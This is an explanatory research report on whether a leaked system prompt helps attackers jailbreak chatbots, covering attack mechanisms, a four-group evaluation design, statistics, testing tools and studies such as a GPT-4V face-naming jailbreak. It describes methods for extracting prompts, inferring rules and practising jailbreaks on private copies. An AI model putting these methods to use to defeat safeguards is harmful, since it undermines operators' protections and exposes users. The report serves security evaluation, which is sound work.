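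Tool permissions are one safeguard that a disclosed prompt can weaken. Zheng and colleagues report that Claude Code's main agent assigns work to subagents with different powers. One explores files but may not change them, while another runs commands under detailed rules about what it may do to a code repository. An attacker who knew this would know to target only the command-running agent for a destructive action. The information is probably most useful in an indirect injection, because an attacker who plants text in a web page can't ask the agent what it can do.

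Details about a tool in a disclosed prompt lead to harm only if the tool acts on the model's requests without an adequate check of its own. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that says administrators may modify user records. An attacker who reads it learns that an administrator role exists and may try to obtain it, but knowing about the role doesn't grant its permissions. If the application checks roles on its server, a user who convinces the model that they are an administrator still can't change the records. The same user may succeed, even without having seen the prompt, if the application lets the model decide who is an administrator.

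Yang and colleagues cite a published report that an attacker could use information from the leaked system prompt of Windsurf, a coding agent, to misuse a web-reading tool and send out configuration files. They describe the tool as insufficiently protected. The case shows that a leak can contribute to a real attack, but it doesn't show how often the same attack would have worked without the leak. Users can also learn about many tools from a product's documentation or by asking the chatbot, which has good reason to explain what it can do.

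### A private copy of the product

An attacker who has the full prompt can put it into another copy of the same model and practise jailbreaking it there, where the operator can't see failed attempts or close the attacker's account. Unlike the other four mechanisms, this one doesn't depend on the prompt containing particular information.

The benefit depends on how often an attempt that works on the copy also works on the real product. Suppose the operator blocks an account after *k* failed attempts, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The attacker's chance of at least one success is

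1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is 2% and *k* is 5, the chance of success is about 10%. If the attacker sends only attempts that worked on the copy, and 20% of these also work on the product, the chance rises to 67%. If the copy resembles the product so little that attempts that work on the copy are no more likely than others to work on the product, *p* stays at 2% and the chance stays at about 10%.

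An attacker might get most of that increase without a leak by renting the same model, writing a plausible prompt for a pharmacy chatbot and practising on that. If 15% of the attempts that worked on this rough copy also worked on the product, the chance of success would be about 56%, and the leaked prompt would add about 11 or 12 percentage points, not 57. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fair test has to compare a copy built from the leaked prompt with one built from a guess.

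Yang and colleagues report that every leaked prompt in their study contained enough core logic to reconstruct the application's functions, though a copy may not refuse the same requests as the original. The attacker also has to use the same underlying model. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to identify that model, since some models output the wrong developer's name.

A copy built from the prompt alone lacks the original product's external filters, private documents and permission checks on tools, so an attempt that succeeds on the copy may fail at the original's first filter. If the copy runs on a hosted model, the model's provider may notice the attempts even though the product's operator can't. An attacker can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computer, but only if the product uses that model.

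### The pharmacy chatbot

The five mechanisms affect the pharmacy's safeguards differently. Suppose its prompt contains the exception for pharmacists and a note on which medicines the input filter blocks, and that the attacker has recovered every line correctly.

| Prompt line disclosed | Safeguard affected | Does it still hold if enforced outside the model? | Evidence for the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
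| **Rules and exceptions:** give only the printed dose, except to users logged in as pharmacists | Prompt rule on doses | Partly. The website can verify the login, but a filter on replies may miss a dose. | Tested with an airline policy that the researchers supplied |
| **Filter criteria and refusal wording:** the medicines that the filter blocks, and the sentence that sends customers to a pharmacist | External filter and prompt rule | Partly. The filter still runs, but the attacker knows which names to avoid. | Argued |
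| **Format and style:** the headings and phrasing of the rules | All prompt rules, if a forged rule passes for a real one | Yes for checks in ordinary software. A filter that is a language model may be open to imitation too. | Role confusion tested; use of a leaked prompt only argued |
| **Tool names and permissions:** look up orders only for the customer who is logged in | Tool permission | Yes. The database returns only that customer's orders. | Argued, with incident reports |
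| **Full prompt:** every line | Prompt rules, and trained refusals where the prompt influences them | Yes for permissions, and largely for filters, since the attacker can't practise against them on the copy. | Argued |

The pharmacy can protect orders completely in software, because the model has no order data until the database supplies it. Doses are harder to protect, because the model learned about medicines in training and could state a dose without calling any tool. Software can then only inspect the reply, and a filter may miss a dose that the model spells out in words or spreads over several sentences. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend output validation and deterministic checks outside the model for critical behaviour. Even with a good check on doses, though, knowing the exception to the dose rule would still be of some use to an attacker.

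### Safeguards the prompt never describes

A leaked prompt should do little to weaken a safeguard that it doesn't mention. The pharmacy's prompt contains nothing about the model's trained refusal to help make poison. Someone who reads its text on opening hours, doses and order numbers learns nothing about which requests for poison might succeed. The prompt also reveals nothing about an input filter that the pharmacy bought from another company and never described to the model.

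Attackers could often guess the general refusals in a system prompt without seeing it. Of the 46 recovered prompt texts that Zheng and colleagues analysed, 83% ruled out help with illegal activity and 46% ruled out malware or cyberattacks.

One result from the airline experiment suggests that defeating trained refusals and getting round a developer's rules are separate problems. Nakash and colleagues tried DAN, a widely shared jailbreak in which the model plays a character without restrictions. It succeeded in 35.0% of runs, compared with 42.5% for the plain customer, so a technique designed to defeat general restrictions gave no advantage against the airline's rules. The researchers did not test whether knowing a product's rules helps someone obtain harmful content that the model's training forbids, but there is no obvious reason why it should.

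A model's trained refusals respond to the same token sequence that contains the prompt's rules, so the prompt can affect a refusal that it never mentions. For example, a model instructed to act as a pharmacy's assistant may discuss medicines more readily than the same model without that instruction. Someone who knows the prompt could notice this, or discover it by testing the prompt on a copy of the model. The prompt could also make the model more cautious. It can't affect an external filter in this way if the filter never receives it.

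### Inferring rules from refusals

Users can infer some of a chatbot's rules from what it refuses, even if its system prompt never leaks. According to OWASP, attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of the rules by sending messages and observing the results, without seeing the exact wording.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried this with trained refusals. They chose Tulu-3-8B, an open model with public safety-training data, so they could compare their findings with the 36 topics it had learned to refuse. They used prefilling, which means they wrote the first words of the model's reply and the model continued from there. They collected the sensitive topics the model listed and used them to find related ones. For each new topic, they had the model produce six requests and counted the topic as refused if the model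 declined at least half the time.

The method found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's abstract, though the breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77%, with fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics in the harm-related categories, such as malicious uses and privacy. Most of the topics they missed were ones the model declines for other reasons, such as requests to share a dream.

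Asking was less informative with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model. Asking did not reveal the model's refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which prefilling did find. Most chatbot customers can't prefill its replies, so they would have to rely on asking and on watching what it refuses. The experiment also recovered only broad topics, not which requests within a topic were permitted or forbidden.

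An attacker might learn about external filters in a similar way. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that they used responses from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to train an imitation of those systems' safeguards. They report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 and less than $85 in fees.

An attacker can learn some of a chatbot's rules by watching it refuse a few dozen requests, which reduces how much a leaked prompt helps. A test that gives the attacker without the prompt only one attempt would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the leak.

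Some rules are much easier to infer than others. OWASP's bank customer could find a transaction limit by asking for different amounts. If the limit were a multiple of $100 up to $10,000, seven consistent answers would be enough, because each can rule out about half of the remaining amounts. An exception for users logged in as pharmacists is harder to find, because a customer who doesn't think to ask about pharmacists could be refused many times without learning that it exists. Inferring a rule also requires sending messages that the operator can see, and inconsistent answers from the model make the inferred rule less certain.

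## How evaluators test whether leakage helps a jailbreak

An attacker can learn or guess some of a chatbot's rules without its system prompt, so evaluators have to compare attackers who have the prompt with equally capable attackers who don't. The gain from disclosure is the difference between their success rates (*s*₁ − *s*₀ in the earlier arithmetic). The common testing tools use separate tests to measure how easily a model leaks its prompt and how easily someone can jailbreak it, and the gain can't be calculated from the two scores.

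### Why separate scores can't show a chain

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that extracting a prompt does not establish that a jailbreak has succeeded. A model may fail extraction and jailbreak tests for the same underlying reason.

Suppose an evaluator tests a standard set of jailbreaks on 100 models, half with weak safety training and half with strong. The jailbreaks don't use leaked system prompts, so leakage has no effect on their success. They work 40% of the time on the weakly trained models, 45 of which leak their prompts, and 5% of the time on the strongly trained models, 5 of which leak. The average success rate is then 36.5% among the 50 models that leak and 8.5% among the 50 that don't. This difference of 28 percentage points is due entirely to training.

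There are signs in real systems that leakage and jailbreaks have a common cause. For example, OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training improved resistance to both. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe HouYi, a study by Liu and colleagues that found 31 of 36 commercial applications vulnerable to prompt injection. The consequences included stolen prompts and unrestricted use of the underlying models, both of which can follow directly from the same weakness.

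A comparison across models can also hide a real effect of leakage, because the prompts that would help an attacker most may belong to products whose developers worked hardest to prevent leaks. Evaluators could try to adjust for the strength of each model's training, but they have no independent measure of it. They can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose which testers see the prompt.

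### Four groups of testers

To test the pharmacy chatbot, an evaluator would set up one deployment with a fixed model version, system prompt, filters and tools, and randomly divide the testers into four groups. The first group gets no prompt, the second gets the true prompt, the third gets the prompt as an earlier extraction recovered it, and the fourth gets a plausible false prompt. The chatbot keeps its system prompt throughout, so the groups differ only in what the testers know. Removing the prompt from the chatbot would test something else, because it would remove the rules as well as the testers' knowledge of them.

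Every group works on the same forbidden requests with the same number of attempts. Each attempt is a new conversation in which the tester pursues one request within a fixed number of messages. The requests should include some that only the system prompt forbids, such as a dose not printed on the package, and some that the model's training forbids, such as help with making a poison. The evaluator should report results for the two kinds separately, because knowing the prompt may help testers with doses but not with poisons, and an average would hide this difference.

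The testers who aren't given the prompt should be adaptive attackers who can read the pharmacy's website, ask the chatbot ordinary questions and learn from its refusals. If they only tried a fixed list of jailbreaks, their low success rate would make the prompt look more useful than it is. Some of them may extract the prompt, which the evaluator can detect by searching the logs for its text. Excluding these testers would probably remove some of the most skilled ones, so it is better to keep them in their original group and report how often this happened, even though the measured gain will then be a little too low.

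A human tester can't forget a prompt after reading it, so nobody should serve in two groups on the same deployment. An AI agent can start again with an empty memory, but it may have learned a published prompt, such as Grok's, during training. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing a new prompt for the experiment.

The false prompt is the hardest part to get right. It should be written by someone who knows the pharmacy's website but has not seen the true prompt, in the same format and at about the same length. It will share some rules with the true prompt, since anyone would guess that a pharmacy chatbot has to be careful about doses. This overlap is useful because the comparison then shows what the true prompt adds to an informed guess. If the false prompt were obviously wrong, testers would ignore it, and their group would in effect become a second no-prompt group. Several false prompts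 are better than one, because a single prompt might be unusually accurate or misleading. Everyone who receives a prompt, true or false, should get the same warning that it may contain errors. Otherwise, testers with the true prompt might try harder because they trust it.

Suppose that, after 200 attempts per group, the success rate is 12% with no prompt, 15% with the false prompt, 20% with the recovered prompt and 25% with the true one. The groups then give these comparisons:

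| Comparison | What it isolates | Invented result in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True prompt minus no prompt | The gain from disclosure | 13 (5.5 to 20.5) |
| False prompt minus no prompt | The effect of having any plausible text to work from | 3 (−3.7 to 9.7) |
| True prompt minus false prompt | What accurate information adds to a good guess | 10 (2.2 to 17.8) |
| Recovered prompt minus no prompt | What the attacker gains from the text that extraction really yields | 8 (0.9 to 15.1) |
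| True prompt minus recovered prompt | What errors and omissions in the recovery cost the attacker | 5 (−3.2 to 13.2) |
| Recovered prompt minus false prompt | Whether the recovered text is better than a guess | 5 (−2.4 to 12.4) |

Comparing recovered prompts with false ones matters for studies such as *Just Ask*, in which Zheng and colleagues usually had no original prompt to check their recoveries against. If a model's generic self-description helps testers jailbreak it no more than a guess does, whether it counts as a leak makes little practical difference.

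### From the gain to the whole chain

The interval for the gain from disclosure comes from the standard error of a difference between two proportions. With *n* attempts in each group, this is

√[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*n* ].

For success rates of 25% and 12%, with 200 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the 13-point difference runs from 5.5 to 20.5 points. This is fairly good evidence of some gain, but the size is uncertain, since the top of the interval is nearly four times the bottom.

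Detecting smaller differences requires much larger experiments. The evaluator would need about 1,100 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 20% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. The invented experiment is therefore too small to settle whether errors in the recovered prompt matter.

For a real attacker, who recovers the prompt with probability *r*, the success rate for the whole chain is

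*r* × *s*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *s*₀.

With *r* at 80%, this is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 12% = 22.4%. Trying to extract the prompt first adds 10.4 points, which is 80% of the 13-point gain from disclosure.

This calculation assumes that a recovered prompt is as useful as the true one. With the invented 20% success rate for recovered prompts, the chain succeeds in 18.4% of attempts, so trying to recover the prompt first adds 6.4 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that a failed recovery leaves the attacker no worse off. If the product responds to suspicious requests by blocking the account or applying a stricter filter, later attempts will succeed less than 12% of the time.

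The calculation further assumes that whether recovery succeeds is independent of how vulnerable the product is to the later attack. In a single deployment, this could fail if the chatbot is more guarded at some times than others, for example because the operator switches a filter on and off. The assumption is much less safe when evaluators average over many products. Suppose one chatbot always leaks but its prompt is useless to an attacker, and another never leaks but its prompt would add 26 points. The average recovery rate is 50% and the average gain is 13 points, so multiplying them gives an expected gain of 6.5 points from trying to recover the prompt. The actual gain is zero for both chatbots. Evaluators should do the calculation for each product before averaging the results.

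### Repeated attempts on the same request

The interval above treats the 200 attempts as independent. But an evaluator might choose 20 requests and have testers try each one ten times. Some requests usually succeed and others nearly always fail, so ten attempts at one request provide less information than one attempt at each of ten requests.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect,

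1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of attempts per request and ρ the correlation between results for the same request. If *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 attempts contain about as much information as 54 independent ones. If each group had its own set of requests, the interval for the 13-point gain would widen to between −1.4 and 27.4. The same results would then be compatible with no gain at all.

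The evaluator can recover much of the lost precision by giving all four groups the same 20 requests and calculating the gain for each request separately. Differences in difficulty between requests then largely cancel, and the width of the interval depends on how much the gain varies from one request to the next. With human testers, one very skilled person can account for most of a group's successes, so the analysis should group results by tester as well as by request.

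### Search budgets and conversations

The gain from disclosure also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once 47% of the time without the leaked prompt and 76% with it, a gain of 29 percentage points, compared with 13 for a single attempt. With 30 attempts, the gain would almost disappear, as the success rates would be 98% and nearly 100%, though the prompt would still save the attacker some time. Evaluators should therefore report success rates for several numbers of attempts, since a single figure may come from one at which the prompt matters most or least.

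A very small budget of rounds particularly disadvantages the group without the system prompt. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, for instance, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave their automated attack only two rounds to find a jailbreak when they withheld the system prompt from it.

If every group gets the same number of jailbreak attempts, the experiment measures the value of knowing the system prompt. To measure whether trying to recover the prompt is worthwhile, the evaluator must also count recovery attempts towards the limit. Suppose an attacker has ten conversations. Using all ten for jailbreak attempts gives a 72% chance of at least one success, again treating attempts as independent. If the attacker uses three for recovery, with an 80% chance of obtaining an accurate prompt, the overall chance of a successful jailbreak rises to 81%. If recovery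 takes five conversations for the same 80% chance, the overall chance is 70%, slightly lower than without trying to recover the prompt.

Tests limited to a single message can underestimate both leakage and jailbreaks, since many techniques take several messages. Zheng and colleagues report that extracting the system prompt took an average of 4.8 turns on closed commercial models but only 1.3 on community fine-tunes, which are open models that users have trained further. A multi-turn test is best scored by conversation, because counting messages would record a jailbreak that succeeds on the tenth message as nine failures and one success.

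The tester should also start a new conversation after recovering the prompt, at least when the aim is to measure how much the prompt's contents help an attacker. A chatbot that has just recited its instructions has that exchange in its context and may comply more readily with the next request, whatever the instructions contain. An attacker would exploit this, so a second test within one conversation is worthwhile. But the extra success would come from the conversation, and an attacker who found the same prompt on GitHub would not get it.

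### Grading errors

Evaluators can most easily tell whether an attempt succeeded when the forbidden result leaves a record in ordinary software. If the chatbot must not release another customer's order, the evaluator can check whether the database returned it. NEVAN's planted secret made leakage equally easy to check. For harmful text, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge, and its mistakes affect the measured gain from leakage.

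Suppose the judge misses 20% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. True success rates of 12% and 25% then appear as 14.0% and 23.75%, and the gain shrinks from 13 points to just under 10. Errors that differ between groups are worse, because they can create a gain where there is none. Testers who know the pharmacy's prompt will probably use its vocabulary and get replies that quote the rule on doses, and a judge might mistake such a reply for a forbidden dose. If this raised the false positive rate in that group from 5% to 15%, and the true success rate were 12% in both groups, the evaluator would measure a false gain of nearly 9 points.

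Human reviewers should therefore check a sample from every group without knowing which group each reply came from. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, lets users run an automatic judge on replies that people have already labelled and compare the accuracy of different models and settings (Microsoft, 2026). A judge that performs well on those examples may still be misled by replies shaped by one product's system prompt, so the evaluator also needs labelled replies from the experiment itself. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend that a language-model judge never be the only decider of consequential outcomes.

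A low success rate does not always mean that a safeguard worked. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, compares the rate of unsafe replies under attack with the rate for the same kinds of request stated plainly, and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. Across 11 categories of hazard in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the gap ranges from −2.64 to 15.11 percentage points, so in at least one category models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. One possible explanation in the paper is that the model recognised the attack, which would be a success for safety. Others would not be, such as a model that could not decode a disguised request or an evaluator that could not understand a disguised reply.

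The same ambiguity could affect an experiment on leakage. A tester who has the true prompt might copy its format in a long message that a small model can't follow. The attempt would fail, but the tester would learn little about the safeguard or about how well the message would work on a more capable model.

### Results that expire

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that a particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, although the underlying vulnerability remains. A measured gain from leakage can also go out of date. A model update can change the success rates with and without the leaked prompt by different amounts, and the attacker's copy is outdated once the developer rewrites the prompt.

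Model updates during an experiment can also bias its results. If the evaluator tests the no-prompt group one week and the true-prompt group the next, and the provider makes the model harder to jailbreak in between, the gain from the leaked prompt will look too small. Alternating between groups throughout the test spreads the effect of an update across all of them. The evaluator should record the model version and date of every attempt and, where the provider allows it, fix the version.

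Results from different years also need to be compared with care. The overall Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Models may have become more resistant, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cautions that how well an attack works depends on the systems tested, the starting requests and the evaluator. Evaluators would have to run the same test on old and new models to show that the models improved.

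### What current tests measure

Published tests mostly cover one step of the attack at a time, partly because of how the field defines the problem. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines *prompt extraction* as an attack that tries to reveal the system prompt or other hidden information in the model's context. By this definition, a test is complete once the information is revealed, whatever the attacker does with it.

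OpenAI's tests of its instruction hierarchy covered both system-prompt extraction and jailbreaks. But the researchers did not give recovered prompts to one group of jailbreakers and withhold them from another, so the results don't show whether preventing a leak would have prevented a jailbreak.

The Resilience Gap is a subtraction, like the gain from disclosure, but it measures only the effect of the jailbreak. It compares an attack with a plain request, whereas a test of leakage has to compare two attackers who differ in what they know. The MLCommons results illustrate why the baseline matters. Under attack, the unsafe rates for the 11 hazards lie within eight points of each other, but the gaps range over nearly 18 points, so an attack can raise the unsafe rate by very different amounts for hazards that end up with similar rates.

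garak, an open-source scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA, has a module that measures the leakage link. It takes system prompts from public datasets, 50 by default, sets each one on the model under test, and tries to extract it with a range of techniques. Because the scanner supplies the prompts, it can compare each reply with the original.

The scoring method in garak calculates the share of the system prompt's four-character sequences that appear in the reply. An exact copy scores 1.0, and a copy with minor changes in wording scores about 0.85. A faithful paraphrase or translation may score poorly, even though it could give an attacker the substance of every rule. A reply that consists entirely of a word-for-word excerpt scores 0.95 by default, but this special rule doesn't apply if the model adds a friendly introduction, and the score for the same excerpt can then fall sharply. The stricter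 version of the detector flags only close matches, so it is more useful for detecting copying than for assessing jailbreak risk.

According to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, version 0.14.1 of the scanner added bootstrap confidence intervals for attack success rates. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results at random many times. When each request is attempted more than once, the bootstrap has to resample whole requests with all their attempts, or the intervals will be too narrow.

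Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, also treats extraction as a separate test. Its *Prompt Extraction Plugin* requires the tester to enter the true system prompt, then generates requests for that prompt and grades the replies. The criteria are whether the reply reveals any part of the prompt, whether a refusal gives away sensitive information, and whether the model stays in its role. A model also loses marks for revealing any details of its capabilities, so the pharmacy chatbot could be marked down for telling a customer that it can look up orders, even though customers need to know this.

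Promptfoo has separate tests for extracting the system prompt and for overriding it, and its documentation describes the two as related but different. A product's scores on the two tests may share a common cause, so they can't show on their own whether leakage helps a jailbreak. Promptfoo already has the true prompt, though, so an evaluator could give that prompt to one set of attackers and withhold it from another.

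Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* lists a built-in scenario on content harms with seven categories, including hate, violence, misinformation and leakage. The PyRIT software thus tests for leakage as one bad outcome among several, rather than as a step towards the others. In each scenario, according to Microsoft, the software runs the attacks one after another against all the chosen objectives and then combines the results.

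The toolkit could nevertheless support the four-group design without much change. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* explains that users choose attack techniques separately from objectives. An evaluator could hold both constant and vary only the text the attacking model receives about the product. The same page describes baseline runs, but a baseline without the attack technique would not replace the no-prompt group, which needs the full technique without the prompt.

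### How MITRE ATLAS classifies prompt discovery

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE is an American non-profit whose similar catalogue for ordinary computer networks is a standard reference in security. *ATLAS* sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at a given stage, and has two entries for obtaining a system prompt. One covers attackers who discover the developer's instructions to learn about the system's capabilities and get around its guardrails, and the other covers attackers who extract the prompt as valuable intellectual property.

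PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that draws on the catalogue, lists the wider technique of learning about a model's setup under Discovery, where attackers gather knowledge before deciding how to act. It lists *Extract LLM System Prompt* under Exfiltration, the theft of data. The same leaked text can therefore belong under either heading, depending on what the attacker wants it for.

MITRE's entry on crafting prompts describes attackers who use what they have learned about a system to write messages that bypass its defences. But an attacker may also jailbreak a model to reveal information about the system, according to MITRE's entry on jailbreaks. A leak that results from a jailbreak can't have helped to cause it, so an evaluator who finds both in the logs has to check which came first.

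The catalogue also gives each technique a maturity label. Extraction is "feasible", discovery of the system prompt is "demonstrated" and jailbreaking is "realized". Each label describes one technique on its own, so good documentation of both discovery and jailbreaking does not show that discovering the system prompt makes a jailbreak more likely to work.

Case studies in the catalogue list techniques as numbered steps, each with a note of the step it leads to. In one, researchers analysed the source code of applications built on language models to find functions that could run an attacker's code, and then wrote prompts to trigger them. They used simple jailbreaks only on the applications that refused. The case study shows that this sequence worked, but it gives no success rate for attackers who skipped the analysis, so it can't show how much the analysis contributed.

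## Experiments on chat models

The earliest direct test of whether a leaked system prompt helps a jailbreak dates from October 2023. Wu and colleagues obtained what seemed to be GPT-4V's system prompt and used it to make the model name people in photographs. They attributed much of their success to the leak, but only one of their comparisons supports this, and they describe that comparison in two sentences. Later experiments use newer models, but most either disclose a different kind of defence to attackers or let them practise against the defence as well as telling them about it.

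### Naming people in photographs

OpenAI designed GPT-4V not to identify real people, even celebrities. Wu and colleagues randomly chose 100 photographs of public figures, assuming that the model had seen these people in training and could name them if it didn't refuse.

The researchers first extracted GPT-4V's system prompt, using a request that combined text with an image and worked 72% of the time. OpenAI kept the original confidential, and the researchers do not report checking the recovered text against it. They then gave the text to an attacking model, GPT-4, which looked for weaknesses in it and drafted a jailbreak. If the draft failed, the attacking model received GPT-4V's reply and tried again, up to two rounds.

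For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4V directly who was in each picture and tried a fixed baseline attack that combined two well-known jailbreak techniques. Finally, they improved the automated jailbreaks by hand. They ran every version in English, Chinese and Thai.

| Type of request | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed baseline attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
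| Automated search with the recovered prompt | 59% (52% correct) | 5% (0% correct) | 0% |
| The same, with manual changes | 99% (95% correct) | 82% (65% correct) | 54% (31% correct) |

The main figures count any real person's name as a success, whether or not it belonged to the person in the picture. A wrong name still breaks the model's rule, but it doesn't reveal who is in the photograph. Counting only correct names would change the English results little but the Thai results a good deal, because nearly half of the Thai successes after manual changes were wrong names. In Chinese, all five of the automated search's successes were wrong names.

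### What the ablation isolates

The baseline lacked both the recovered prompt and the automated search, which can use a refusal to revise its next attempt. The gap between 0% for the baseline and 59% for the search therefore cannot be attributed to disclosure alone. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed. Without the recovered prompt, the search found no effective jailbreak in two rounds.

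The ablation is real evidence that the prompt helped, but it is hard to tell how strong, because the paper doesn't report how many searches the researchers ran without the prompt. If each search has probability *p* of finding a jailbreak, the chance that *n* searches all fail is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the prompt made no difference and *p* was 27% with or without it, five searches would all fail about 21% of the time, ten about 4% and twenty about 0.2%. So the result would be weak evidence from five searches but strong evidence from twenty.

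The success rate with the prompt is also unclear. In one passage, the paper reports that about 39% of searches found a jailbreak within two rounds. In another, it gives 12% after one round and 27% after two. Since 12 and 27 add up to 39, the 27% may cover only the second round, but the paper's wording doesn't support this.

Either way, these figures measure how often the search found a jailbreak, while the 59% apparently measures how often those jailbreaks then worked on photographs. The ablation's zero should therefore be compared with 27% or 39%. The distinction matters less to an attacker, who can reuse a working jailbreak on other photographs. At a success rate of 27% or 39%, an attacker would need an average of 3.7 or 2.6 searches, respectively, to find one.

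The search ran for only two rounds and was designed around the system prompt, which it began by analysing for weaknesses. A method designed to work without the prompt might have done better. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, tested PAIR, an automated search that can jailbreak models within twenty queries. With no defensive prompt in place, PAIR succeeded on 63% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 34% of those to GPT-4. Those requests were for harmful text, so the rates don't apply to naming people, but they make it doubtful that an attacker without GPT-4V's prompt would have kept failing for long.

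The experiment also had no group with a plausible false prompt, which the four-group design would require. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that a paraphrase of the prompt also worked, and concluded that an attacker may need only its meaning. If so, an informed guess might work too.

The 99% figure is even less informative about the leak, because the manual changes added other jailbreak techniques, including fictional scenarios, and the researchers did not test the full set without the recovered prompt. In Thai, the automated jailbreaks never worked but the modified versions worked 54% of the time, so the manual changes clearly contributed a lot.

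It is also unclear which safeguard the attack defeated. Wu and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's refusals to its safety training. But they could apparently recover the whole system prompt only when they included an image, which suggests that the prompt contained instructions about images. If one of these was a rule against naming people, the attack may have defeated that rule and not just a trained refusal. The result would then be weak evidence about whether a leaked prompt helps someone obtain, say, instructions for making a poison.

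A limited search turned up no repeat of this ablation on a current chat model, though one may exist.

### How much protection the prompt provides

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could stop a model from naming people in pictures. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. They ran each version compressed to 4 bits and to 8 bits per parameter. The default system prompt asked only for helpful and polite answers, while the safety prompt prohibited naming real people and gave the model a fixed refusal to use. In some runs, they asked the model about its content policy before asking about the picture. The table gives the share of 170 pictures for which the model produced a real name.

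| Model | Default prompt | Safety prompt | Default prompt, policy question first | Safety prompt, policy question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4-bit | 57.6% | 35.3% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
| 7B, 8-bit | 76.5% | 63.5% | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| 13B, 4-bit | 44.7% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| 13B, 8-bit | 67.1% | 8.2% | 32.9% | 11.8% |

The safety prompt worked much better on the larger model, which refused outright in 85% to 92% of cases. The smaller one never refused outright, although it named fewer people than before. The prompt also worked better on the larger model when the researchers asked both models to infer sensitive traits from a face. The larger model stopped inferring religion, politics and financial situation, while the smaller one still guessed at people's mental state in at least 93% of cases.

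The requests seem to have been plain questions, so the results show how well the models followed the safety prompt when nobody was trying to get round it. They also give a rough upper limit on what an attacker could gain from reading the safety prompt. If knowing it let an attacker cancel its effect completely, but helped in no other way, the success rate would return to its level under the default prompt. That would be a gain of 59 percentage points for the larger model in 8-bit form, but only 13 for the smaller one, because the safety prompt had so little effect on that model.

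Factors other than model size also affect this ceiling. Mo and colleagues tested Self-reminder, a hand-written safety prompt, on two 7-billion-parameter models. On Llama-2, it cut the average success rate of five jailbreak methods from 32.6% to 1.4%. On Vicuna, the average was 70.8% with or without it, so an attacker would have gained nothing by learning that it was there.

The policy question unexpectedly made both models name fewer people under the default prompt, which contained no content policy to recall. Under the safety prompt, it helped the smaller model a great deal but made the larger one slightly worse. A chatbot that has just described its rules is therefore not always easier to manipulate, at least when the model is small and the questions are plain.

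### Attackers who know the defence

Mo and colleagues come closer to measuring what disclosure does to a defensive prompt. Their defence is a prefix of 15 tokens that the developer adds to every user message. An algorithm writes it by alternating between two tasks. It first adjusts an attack string to make the model comply with harmful requests, and then adjusts the prefix to make the model refuse them. The prefix also has to leave ordinary answers intact, so the algorithm minimises

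α*L*<sub>benign</sub> + (1 − α)*L*<sub>refusal</sub>,

where *L*<sub>benign</sub> is low if the model still gives good answers to harmless questions, *L*<sub>refusal</sub> is low if it declines harmful ones, and α sets the balance between them. The result looks like gibberish to a human reader.

The researchers measured four jailbreak methods without the prefix, with the prefix hidden from the attacker, and with the prefix known.

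| Jailbreak method | Vicuna-7B: no prefix | Hidden | Known | Llama-2-7B: no prefix | Hidden | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

On average, the attacks were 22.5 points more successful on Vicuna when the attacker knew the prefix, and about 11 points more successful on Llama-2. The share of the prefix's protection that disclosure removed is

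(*s*<sub>known</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>) / (*s*<sub>none</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>),

where each *s* is an average success rate. This comes to 31% for Vicuna and 28% for Llama-2, so the prefix kept roughly 70% of its effect after the attacker learned it.

Disclosure may not account for all of the increase, because the attackers who knew the prefix also had the model's parameters. PAIR and TAP use only a model's replies, yet their success rates also rose, by 12 to 20 points, which makes it less likely that the parameters explain the whole increase. Another possible cause is that attackers could practise against the protected model only when they knew the prefix.

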